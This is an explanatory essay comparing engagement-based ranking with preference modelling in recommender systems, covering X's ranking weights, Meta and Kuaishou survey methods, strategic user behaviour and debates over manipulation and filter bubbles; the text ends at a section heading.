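# Recommender systems that model preferences and those that maximise engagement: manipulation and filter bubbles

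## How a recommender decides what to show

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large to browse. Recommenders order the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, choose the next video on YouTube and TikTok, and suggest products on Amazon and films on Netflix. Most large recommenders use engagement-based ranking. They record engagement signals, such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies, treat each as a sign of interest, and rank highest the items they predict the user will engage with most. An alternative, deep preference modelling, builds a lasting model of what a person wants or values from surveys, stated goals, conversation or inference, and ranks items using that model.

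Some critics say engagement-based ranking gives people content they cannot resist and later regret. They say it may also put people in a filter bubble, where personalisation, rather than their own choices, narrows what they see. Critics of deep preference modelling worry about what a company could do with such an intimate model of its users. Judging either criticism requires some knowledge of how recommenders work.

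### From candidates to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of its code, first in March 2023 and several times since. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished "For You" timeline. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from accounts they don't, found through models of the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a ranking model estimates the probability that the user will react in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying and reposting. A formula combines the 15 estimates into one score. After some further adjustments and filtering, the software sorts the posts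 by score and inserts advertisements and suggested accounts.

The adjustments can be large. Bekavac and Mayer traced one reply, from an account the viewer does not follow, through the whole process. The code's default settings multiplied the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the account, and by 0.75 again because it was a reply, which left 0.5625 of the original score.

Recommenders work in stages because they have to be fast. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes an early-stage model at LinkedIn that has to score tens of thousands of candidates per request within about 120 milliseconds. It is small by current standards, with roughly a million parameters, and predicts only three things: a click, a "contribution" (a like, comment or share) and a long look. Larger models then score the candidates that remain. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language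 Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which one network takes in all the available information about the user, the item and the moment, including the time of day and the type of device, and has a separate output for the probability of each reaction.

The system then records how the user responds, including when they scroll past. These records become training data for the next version of the model, which chooses what people see next and so generates more records. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats this loop as the central fact about recommenders, because errors compound in it. People can react only to what the system has shown them. Someone who has never come across a gardening video has no record of liking gardening, so the data cannot distinguish them from someone who finds gardening dull. Items at the top of a list also attract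 more clicks regardless of their quality, and a model trained on those clicks may overestimate their quality.

### The value formula

Engineers call the formula that combines the predictions a value model. In its plainest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is how much that reaction counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes estimating the p's as a forecasting task and setting the w's as a judgement by the platform. Data alone cannot settle, for example, whether a reply should count for ten times as much as a like.

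For years outsiders had to guess how X weighted different user actions. In the release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights had a default of zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. X published working values in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists weights of 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report, also gives the negative weights, which are −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

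The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react in a given way, not the number of likes or reports a post has collected. X's developers added a note the next day to explain this, because people had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average over a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would barely affect the score without a very large weight. If a post has a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.01 per cent chance of a report, the like adds 0.05 to its score, the reply adds another 0.05, and the report subtracts about 0.023, a noticeable penalty but far too small to cancel the other two.

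Any list of these weights goes out of date quickly. A reply counted 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5 in August 2026. According to Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which tracks the releases, by December a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had moved to −55.72.

Changing the weights sometimes has surprisingly little effect on what a recommender shows. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election, and swapped in the 2026 weights. The new order of posts had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one. This is probably because a post likely to get one reaction is often likely to get the others too, so shifting weight between reactions moves few posts. The weights matter when the predictions disagree. Li and Gao also point out that adding up the weighted predictions is itself a choice, because it lets any reaction substitute for any other at a fixed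 rate, so a post unlikely to get replies can make up for it with likes. They tested a rule that shrinks a post's whole score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. In their simulation, the rule cut the share of exposure going to posts that link to low-credibility sites by up to about 8 per cent. Almost no reweighting that stayed close to X's existing order came near that reduction.

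People don't necessarily choose each weight themselves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Baseline and Incremental* that Instagram uses an automated search to adjust the weights, running live experiments on users to look for the combination that does best on a few top-level metrics. People choose the metrics rather than the individual weights. For changes of the kind they describe, the engineers report gains in sessions and daily active users, which they class as measures of visits and retention (whether people come back to the service).

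Chen and colleagues also show that a predicted reaction can depend only loosely on the item itself. Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits. To correct for this, they keep the raw prediction in the formula and add a separately weighted term for how far a post exceeds a baseline, such as the viewer's usual rate of liking posts.

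### Three meanings of "what people want"

The reactions so far are all things people do, and a preference inferred from them is called a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that people report when asked. Someone might save a documentary to a watchlist and say in a survey that they would like more documentaries, then spend every evening that week watching a crime show. Their stated preference is for documentaries, but their revealed preference is for the crime show.

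Their reflective preference is what they would want after thinking about it, and neither their clicks nor their survey answer settles what that is. They might regret how they spent their evenings and wish the documentary had started playing instead. Or they might decide that a crime show is exactly right after a day's work, and that their survey answer described the person they would like to be. The choice that sounds more improving isn't necessarily their reflective preference, so a survey answer can be misleading, just as a click can.

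A ranking formula can combine more than one prediction. For example, a system ranking three videos might predict how many seconds the viewer will watch each one and the chance that the viewer would afterwards judge it worth the time. A platform could learn to make the second prediction from survey answers.

| Video | Predicted watch time | Chance of "worth the time" | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
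|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 seconds | 0.30 | 1.150 | 1.30 |
| B | 30 seconds | 0.80 | 1.000 | 1.40 |
| C | 40 seconds | 0.55 | 1.075 | 1.35 |

Ranking by watch time alone gives the order A, C, B, while ranking by judged worth alone gives B, C, A. A combined score is seconds/50 + w × worth, where dividing by 50 puts the two quantities on a similar scale and w is the weight on worth. At w = 0.5 the order is A, C, B, and at w = 1 it is B, C, A. All three videos score 1.24 at w = 0.8, so the designer can reverse the order by raising w from 0.79 to 0.81, even though the viewer, videos and forecasts stay the same.

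Video C, which lies exactly halfway between the other two on both measures, never comes first at any weight. A designer who wanted a compromise like C to lead the feed would need a different kind of formula. If an automated search like Instagram's chose w, the result would depend on what the search was set to maximise. Maximising watch time this evening would put A first, while maximising the number of viewers still present in three months might put B first, if people return to services whose videos they judge worth the time.

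E-commerce sites already use mixed formulas like this. The ranker in *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) scores each product with a weighted sum of the predicted chances that a shopper will click on it, add it to the basket and buy it, plus a weighted term for how well it matches the search. The weights sum to one, so more weight for relevance means less for engagement, and the developers tuned the balance through offline tests and live trials. However, relevance to a search is much easier to grade than whether a user's time was well spent.

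### What the system holds and what it ranks by

The data a recommender holds about a person and the objective it uses to rank items are separate design choices, though arguments about these systems often conflate them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, make a similar distinction between the information a system can have and what it optimises for, and treat each as something people can contest separately.

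A recommender that holds detailed information about its users can be built to maximise engagement, and one that knows little about them can be built to serve their preferences. Notes that X published with its code in May 2026 list the information the system loads about a user at each request, including followed topics, the internet address, the web of mutual follows and a history of what it has already served. The system uses all of this to rank posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagement. Grundy, a program that the computer scientist Elaine Rich built in 1979, had no log of anyone's behaviour. It asked readers a few questions, used the answers to assign them to stereotypes, and suggested books they might like.

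When most people hear "preference modelling", they picture a rich profile combined with a preference objective. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a user sets a weight between −1 and 1 on each of 19 human values, and a language model, GPT-4o, scores the values that each post in the user's X feed expresses. The system multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value, adds the results for each post, and reorders the feed by these totals. An invented user, Jeanne, raises the weights on values to do with caring for others and lowers most of those to do with getting ahead, but raises "achievement" because she likes to hear how her colleagues are doing.

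| | Ranks by predicted engagement | Ranks by what the person wants or values |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin profile** | A news site's "most read" box, with one order for every visitor, set by clicks | Grundy, suggesting books from a handful of answers |
| **Rich profile** | X's "For You" feed, drawing on follows, location clues and viewing history | A feed that follows a user's own weights on 19 values |

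"Rich" here means revealing. Nineteen numbers take up less room than an afternoon's clicks, yet they may tell a stranger more about Jeanne.

A recommender can also hold data that it does not use for ranking. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's language model, Grok, can label each post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can log how many posts of each kind it served to each viewer. This logging is off by default, and the release does not show what else might read the log.

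A company can change its recommender's objective more easily than it can rebuild its profiles of users, which take months or years to accumulate. The objective is a line in a formula, and Chen and colleagues report that at Instagram, adding a term to that formula is a configuration change that ships within hours. A company that built a detailed model of its users' values in order to serve them could technically be using it to maximise watch time by the next day.

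### From star ratings to language models

Early recommenders mostly relied on what people said they liked. The methods of the late 1990s matched users with similar tastes, often by their ratings, and in the Netflix Prize, which De Pasquale and colleagues date to 2006–2010, researchers competed to predict ratings more accurately. But most people rate very little, while everyone produces behavioural data just by using a service, and these implicit signals replaced ratings as the main input. YouTube at first relied heavily on clicks, then switched to watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations and think both may be true. One is that ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and the other is that longer viewing let YouTube sell more advertising. From the late 2010s, short-video apps, especially TikTok, made even more use of behaviour.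 Their clips start automatically, so how long someone watches before swiping away is a signal even if they never tap a button.

X adopted this later. Its 2023 code did not appear to predict whether a user would pause over a post, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* counted that in the company's favour, because people stop to look at things they would never choose to share. According to Antipov, prolonged viewing was among the reactions X predicted by August 2026. The newest change is the use of language models. X now builds its ranking model on Grok's architecture, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told investors that the company is working to merge language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A language model can condense years of activity into a written description of someone's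 tastes, moods and aims. It can also take instructions in ordinary sentences, a much more capable version of Grundy's questions.

### Where the views part

There are three competing views on how these systems should be used. The first is that behaviour is the best guide, because data on what people do is plentiful, current and harder to misrepresent than what they say. The second is that systems should model what people want on reflection, because people act on impulse and habit as well as desire. The third is that a detailed profile is dangerous whatever the system's current objective, because whoever holds it can use it to steer the person it describes. The extreme form of steering is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

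Much of the disagreement is about facts. If people nearly always engage with the same items they would choose on reflection, the case for modelling their reflective judgement is much weaker. If the two often differ, those who defend ranking by behaviour have to explain why the difference does no harm. It therefore matters whether engagement-ranked feeds alter people's opinions or well-being, and whether personalisation narrows what they see. The fear of profiles depends on whether knowing someone's psychology makes that person easier to steer. It also depends on whether a recommender can learn to produce preference shifts (changes in what people want caused by what it shows them) because people with altered wants are easier to satisfy. If either is true, a further question is whether letting users see, correct and delete the profile would help, or whether the company would still hold everything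 it needed to influence them.

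## The case for ranking by what people do

Economists often judge what people want by what they choose, and many engineers who build recommenders use the same reasoning to argue for engagement signals.

1. Acting on a preference costs a person time, effort or money, while stating one costs almost nothing, so actions are better evidence.
2. Everyone who uses a service produces behavioural data, while few people answer surveys or change their settings.
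3. People misreport what they want, even when they mean to be honest.
4. People can leave a service that serves them badly, so a company that wants them back tomorrow has to serve them well.
5. A company that overrides people's choices for their own good is being paternalistic.

If all this is true, a recommender should learn from behaviour and aim for retention. The argument holds even if some clicks aren't signs of enjoyment, as long as behaviour is a better guide on the whole than the alternatives.

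### Actions and answers

The argument works best where people can soon tell whether an item has helped them. Suppose a student looks for help with integration by parts and finds forty tutorials. Students who get lost give up on a video within a minute or two, while those who can follow it watch to the end and come back for the next one. After several thousand students have used the tutorials, the most-watched one is probably the best or close to it, and no experts had to review them.

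*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains why ranking by what people do doesn't work for everything. Engagement measures an immediate reaction, which is fine for jokes and pictures because people can judge them on the spot. But readers of a headline can see only that it is intriguing, not whether it is true. Cunningham compares this to selling apples only by their looks, which would fill the shops with good-looking, tasteless apples. A calculus student can judge a tutorial better than a news reader can judge a headline, since the next exercise will show whether the tutorial worked.

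There is some evidence that actions are more informative when they take more effort. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Participants had generally found that effortful reactions matter more for long-term retention, so that a long comment counts for more than a short one, and a repost with added text for more than a bare repost. The same reasoning implies that a view started by autoplay deserves little weight, because it took no effort from the viewer.

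Behavioural data are also far more plentiful. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a workshop where companies that run recommenders said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control. Platforms also have few survey answers, so they train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with people's real answers at about 0.2, so they account for only about 4 per cent of the variation.

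Surveys have one statistical advantage, which is that a platform can send them to a random sample of users. A small share of users produces most of the engagement, so a model trained on engagement learns disproportionately from them. Defenders of ranking by behaviour can reply that a personalised feed needs information about each user, and a random sample leaves out nearly all of them.

Survey answers are also unreliable. Workshop participants said that people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and that "Does this post make you angry?" gets quite different answers from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative". Platforms also test several wordings and choose between them by comparing the answers with internal measures of quality, so the results partly reflect the company's own view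 of quality.

But behaviour also depends on how a company sets up the choice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document disclosed in a court case. When users had to switch on a setting that hid like counts, 0.72 per cent did so. When the setting was on by default, 35 per cent left it on. It is hard to say which figure reflects what users prefer. A defender would probably say that most people leave the setting alone because they don't care much about like counts. That seems plausible here, but it also means that leaving a setting alone is weak evidence of what people want.

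### From clicks to return visits

Platforms learned early that raw clicks are a poor target. YouTube says that views fell by 20 per cent as soon as it added watch time to its recommendations. It kept the change, and retention rose in the long run. According to Cunningham, executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured by how many people use the service each day, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it.

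Ranking by predicted engagement seems to bring people back. Cunningham puts the long-run gain over a reverse-chronological feed at 1 to 9 per cent more daily users and 10 to 99 per cent more time spent. When researchers moved people to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. However, these comparisons used the platforms' full ranking systems, which include quality scores and many other adjustments. They show that the full systems retain people, but not that predicted engagement does so alone.

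A recommender can't directly rank posts by how much they add to retention, because nobody can observe the effect of a single post. *PrefRec* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023) points out that when someone starts visiting more often, there is no way to know which recommendation was responsible. Platforms therefore predict things they can observe, and use long experiments to learn which of those predictions correlate with people coming back.

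Platforms combine so many signals mainly because of experiments on their users. Facebook removed some of its quality adjustments for a random group of users, including its penalties for clickbait and for links to pages stuffed with advertising. After a month, that group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

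Cunningham gives a formula for how a company that cares only about retention should weigh engagement against quality. Measure everything in standard deviations from the average, and assume the quantities are jointly normal. Let a be the correlation between a post's predicted engagement and its effect on retention, b the correlation between its quality and its effect on retention, and c the correlation between engagement and quality. The expected effect on retention of a post with engagement e and quality q is

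[(a − bc)e + (b − ac)q] / (1 − c²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.4, b is 0.1 and c is −0.3, so that engaging posts tend to be of lower quality. The weights are then about 0.47 on engagement and 0.24 on quality. Quality gets about half the weight of engagement, although its correlation with retention is only a quarter as large, because the formula corrects for the tendency of high engagement to go with low quality. A clickbait post with e = 1 and q = −1 scores 0.23. A duller but sounder post with e = 0.6 and q = 0.5 scores 0.40 and ranks first, although ranking by engagement alone would have put it second.

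So a company can have selfish reasons to show people better things, but it needs patience to act on them. Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments used to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, and YouTube's demotion of trashy videos still looked like a mistake after three weeks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, which pushes design away from long-term value. Defenders of ranking by behaviour can fairly answer that this is a case for longer experiments and better staff incentives, both of which would still rely on behaviour.

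Ranking for retention also protects users only from content that disappoints them. Cunningham reports that demoting abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics often lowers retention, because many users like such content. A defender of ranking by behaviour can accept this and still support limits on it, on the grounds that it harms other people even if the viewer wants it.

### People who train their feeds

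Treating actions as good evidence assumes that people react only to the item in front of them. If they know the system is tracking them, they may also be reacting to the system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657.

Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest only to behave as they would on a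 service like Spotify. The player actually chose every song at random, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people believed.

People who thought the algorithm was watching their likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it was timing them. The group with no information fell in between, about three songs from each, which suggests that people already use likes partly as messages to the algorithm on the services they know. People who were promised recommendations gave 3.8 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.1 more songs within five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to send more feedback.

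Some participants may have taken the remark about likes as a request to press the button. That would not easily explain the effect of the promise of recommendations, which did not single out any button. It is less clear how common this behaviour is outside the laboratory. In the 2024 paper, nearly half the participants reported doing something similar on real platforms. In another draft, Cen and colleagues class only about 20 per cent as definite cases and 38 per cent as unclear. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in the hope of hearing more punk: "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." Others browse in private mode, or leave a song they enjoy unliked so that it won't take over their feed.

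People also act with other users in mind, so some likes reflect what they want others to see more than their own taste. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 of them had engaged with something, or deliberately avoided it, to influence what other people would see.

Defenders can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that the Blink-182 listener was telling the system what they wanted to hear next, which is more useful to a recommender than their opinion of one song. A strategic like may even be closer to a person's reflective preference than a naive like, since the person has thought about it. But the system can't distinguish strategic likes from naive ones, and the meaning of a like depends on what users believe about the ranking. If a company changes its formula, or publishes the weights as X did, people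 may change their behaviour, and the old data will be a poor guide to what they do next.

### Friends, habits and leaving

People do leave services they dislike. In *How to Blow Up a Timeline*, Wei thinks more people may have tried and abandoned Twitter than any other large social network. But people also stay for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Someone whose running club organises everything on Facebook may dislike the rest of the feed and still open it every day.

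The defenders' best answer is that platforms can test feeds by experiment. They show different feeds to two random groups, while everyone's friends stay on the platform. If more people in one group keep coming back, their friends can't explain the difference. This is right, but retention is still an insensitive measure, because people may stay for their friends and a much worse feed might drive away only a few of them. An experiment on scattered individuals also can't show whether a whole group of friends would be glad to leave together.

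Experiments are less useful for judging habit, because a feed that builds a stronger habit will also do better in the comparison. Xue and colleagues train their system on the assumption that users who visit more often and watch more each time are satisfied. Vendrov and Nixon reject this assumption in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that time spent and daily users are only weakly related to what people care about, and they call the resulting software extremely addictive. In 2021 they added a note accepting that the evidence of concrete harm was weak. One commenter, who would count as a success in YouTube's figures, had been trying to turn off the site's recommendations, which led the commenter to spend more time there than they wanted.

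A defender might say that people are happy with many of their habits, such as listening to the morning radio, and that a company shouldn't decide which habits those are. Regret may also eventually harm a service, as it seems to have done when Facebook let clickbait through. But that harm took more than a month to appear, even though clickbait disappoints people almost at once. A video that people enjoy watching and regret only the next morning might never reduce retention. Economists have modelled the gap between what people do and what they want as a conflict between two selves, and audits of X have asked users about individual posts. Both are relevant to how large the gap is. Waiting longer for results has its own risk, since a system that optimises over years might gain by changing what people want.

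### Paternalism and the Netflix dilemma

According to Cunningham, hard-headed engineers often object that judging quality is paternalistic, since users have already shown their preferences by what they engage with. The objection is serious because someone who chooses a crime show after a day's work has decided how to spend their evening, and a company that shows them a documentary instead is acting on its own idea of a good evening. In the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's post, one sceptic imagined a recommender trained on people's considered judgements that removed all the "unvirtuous fun", until people got bored and stopped using it.

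The objection is strongest against quality scores that a company imposes on everyone. It is much weaker when a viewer has asked for fewer crime shows, because following a request doesn't override anybody. Defenders of ranking by behaviour can reply that hardly anyone makes such requests. In practice the company would write the question, predict most people's answers with a fairly inaccurate model, and treat those predictions as if users had given the answers themselves.

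In the same discussion, a Netflix engineer said that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix recommended what they said they wanted and more of them cancelled, the engineer asked, would that mean their true preference was not to have Netflix? The engineer admitted that the answer was unclear. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours watched, so in theory it should be serving people well as long as they pay for what they want.

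These people may have cancelled because they wanted crime shows all along, whatever they had said. They may have wanted documentaries, but Netflix picked dull ones. Or they may have watched one good documentary a week, found that was enough television, and seen no reason to keep paying. The engineer's test can't separate these cases, because Netflix loses a subscriber in all of them.

Keeping a subscriber doesn't prove that the recommendations satisfy them either. Another commenter recalled that Netflix's old system, which tried to maximise users' ratings of films, was far better at finding good films. The commenter was less satisfied with the newer system but did not mention cancelling.

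To learn what former subscribers wanted, Netflix would have to ask them some months after they left. If they were watching crime shows on another service, those who defend ranking by behaviour would be right about them. But if they were watching less television and were glad of it, the recommender had served them well, even though Netflix would have recorded a failure.

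## The case for ranking by what people want on reflection

Critics of ranking by behaviour mostly accept that behaviour is informative, but they object that companies treat a prediction of what someone will do as knowledge of what that person wants. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it.

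The pantry never runs out of milk, and it sometimes orders something new that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The bags empty quickly, so the pantry orders larger ones, and then more of them. The owner now eats far more than they want to, and would pay almost nothing to keep the pantry. The manufacturer earns nothing from the food and only wants a happy customer who will tell their friends, so greed doesn't explain the failure.

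### Working back from behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because mental states produce behaviour and a designer who cares about the mental states has to infer them from the behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return, and the crew need physics to convert that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, more echoes would not help them. Likewise, more data on snacking would improve the pantry's forecasts of snacking without showing whether the owner was glad to have eaten.

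The usual tests of a recommender can't reveal whether it serves people's impulses or what they want on reflection. Engineers check a model by comparing its predictions with what people went on to do, so a model that predicted every impulsive click would get a perfect score even if users regretted those clicks. Adding more objectives to the value formula doesn't help either, unless one of them measures what the user cares about.

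The paper cites an audit of Facebook that Ludwig and Mullainathan carried out with two other researchers. They found that Facebook's feed ranked posts from friends of a different race lower, even after accounting for the user's interest in the content. But when asked how much they wanted to see particular posts, users rated posts from both groups of friends about equally. A second audit, in India, found the same pattern for Hindu users and their Muslim friends.

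The proposed explanation is that people scroll and react almost automatically, and that these reactions favour people like themselves. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on what people said, which matters because a defender of ranking by behaviour could reply that people give the respectable answer when a question touches on race. Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from a choice that people make more carefully, did not show the bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase it.

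The argument applies only where people's actions conflict with their wishes. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) states that learning from behaviour fails when psychological biases affect the decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is very common and say they struggled to find cases where behaviour plainly reveals a mental state. Their view seems too strong, given how well the calculus student's viewing habits identify a good tutorial.

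They suggest that a platform compare quick actions, such as clicks, with more deliberate ones, such as reading an article to the end, and distrust content where the two diverge. It can also survey a small sample of users carefully, learn how their answers relate to their recorded behaviour, and use that relationship to estimate what everyone else would say. For example, if a survey found that 50-year-old pantry owners regret their Doritos and 18-year-old athletes don't, the manufacturer could apply the finding to millions of customers it never surveyed. In 2023 the four researchers knew of no formal technique for doing this person by person. Platforms have since built several systems that attempt part of it.

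### Asking whether a video matches someone's interests

Meta uses a small survey in this way on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. The User True Interest Survey works in four steps.

1. Each day, Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Meta weights the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who chose to reply, then reduces each answer to a yes or a no.
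3. It trains a small model to predict the yes or no. The model's inputs are mainly the predictions that the large ranking model already makes, along with some extra information about the user and the video.
4. The small model then estimates the chance of a match for any video and any user. Meta adds this estimate to the value formula, where it gives a modest boost to likely matches and demotes unlikely ones. Meta also uses it earlier in the process, to find candidate videos.

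Meta compared the small model with an older rule of thumb for guessing people's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3 to 63.2 per cent. Recall, the share of true matches that the system found, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5 to 71.5 per cent. The 48.3 per cent is the old rule's precision, not the share of videos chosen by engagement ranking that interested people.

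A rough calculation from these figures, not given by Meta, implies that about 39 per cent of the videos in the comparison were matches. Answering "no match" every time would therefore have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is right about ten percentage points more often than that, which is useful, but it is still wrong on more than a quarter of videos.

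In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. The better ratings are partly to be expected, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to this kind of question. The rise in engagement suggests that Reels could follow people's stated interests without losing their attention. But it may also reflect the model's design, because its main inputs are predictions of engagement, and it is better at reweighting those predictions than at finding preferences that they don't capture.

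What interests people can also differ from what they want on reflection. Someone may find celebrity feuds very interesting and still wish they spent less time on them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, distinguish three kinds of survey. Questions about interests measure fairly lasting tastes, questions about values measure underlying attitudes, and questions about satisfaction measure the viewer's experience of the current video. Their system, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, asks a satisfaction question: "Are you satisfied with this video?"

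Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those surveys get a click, so it collects less than one answer for every 10,000 views. The engineers gave the survey its own small set of adjustable parameters inside the ranking model to stop the behavioural data from outweighing the answers. They report higher satisfaction in live tests.

Their check on the survey reveals a problem with the whole approach. They confirmed that satisfied viewers had also watched and reacted more than usual, and took this as a sign that the answers were valid. But if answers always matched behaviour, there would be no reason to collect them. By this test, the cases that matter most to Kleinberg and colleagues, where someone watches to the end and regrets it, would count as evidence that the answers are invalid.

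Meta's method assumes that the link between behaviour and interest holds for the many people who never answer, and that the interest outlasts the video. The second assumption matters more with language models, because they can write a person's interests down as a lasting description. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a video platform grouped people's recent viewing by topic, had a language model name the interest behind each group, and surveyed thousands of users in the United States. Over 80 per cent said the label matched the videos very or extremely closely, while 71 per cent had a strong interest in seeing more. So at least 9 per cent thought the label was accurate but did not have a strong interest in more of the same. Common errors included interests that people had since dropped and interests inferred from a little sporadic viewing.

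### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people who had just seen a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. In separate surveys they asked whether a video matched people's interests (58,872 answers) and "Was this video worth your time?" (76,263 answers).

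The researchers averaged each user's answers within each type of content and correlated the averages. People's intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with whether a video was "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. It was more closely correlated with "worth your time" for learning and do-it-yourself videos, and with interest for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion.

The researchers then tried to predict who would actually come back the next day. A model using 28 days of history, that day's activity and details of the video was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answer to the return question raised this to 83 per cent. Adding either the interest answer or the "worth your time" answer made no significant difference.

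Whether people thought a video was worth their time did not help to predict whether they returned, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that retention tracks value. Their answers about how likely they were to return did help, although one video is such a small part of a day's viewing that perhaps no single answer should matter much. People may have been partly reporting their own habits, since someone who opens the app every morning could say "very likely" after almost any video. These answers were especially informative about people with little recorded history, which fits this explanation but would also fit a real effect of the video.

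To use the survey in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether a user would say they were likely to return. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. Between the two thresholds, its score doesn't change.

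They tested this for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026, and the rate of likes rose by 0.169 per cent. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 per cent. (The paper labels these changes as percentages in one place and as percentage points in another. For sessions per user, only a percentage makes sense.)

Whether the question measures the user's good or the platform's depends on why people expect to return. If they expect to return because they enjoyed learning to fix a bicycle, the two coincide. The fall in reports and "not interested" responses, which was much larger than the gain in sessions, also suggests that people were seeing less that they disliked. But the question asks for a forecast of behaviour, so it doesn't distinguish wanting to return from expecting to. Someone who is trying to use the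 app less could honestly answer "very likely" and wish it were otherwise, and the formula would then give them more of what they are trying to avoid.

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short periods and do not establish longer-run value to users. Their method also assumes that an intention formed just after a video is still informative the next day. A stronger test would ask the same people both questions and look at those who expect to return but say the video wasn't worth their time. If ranking by the return question showed them more of those videos, it would benefit the platform while wasting their time.

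### Ranking by a person's values

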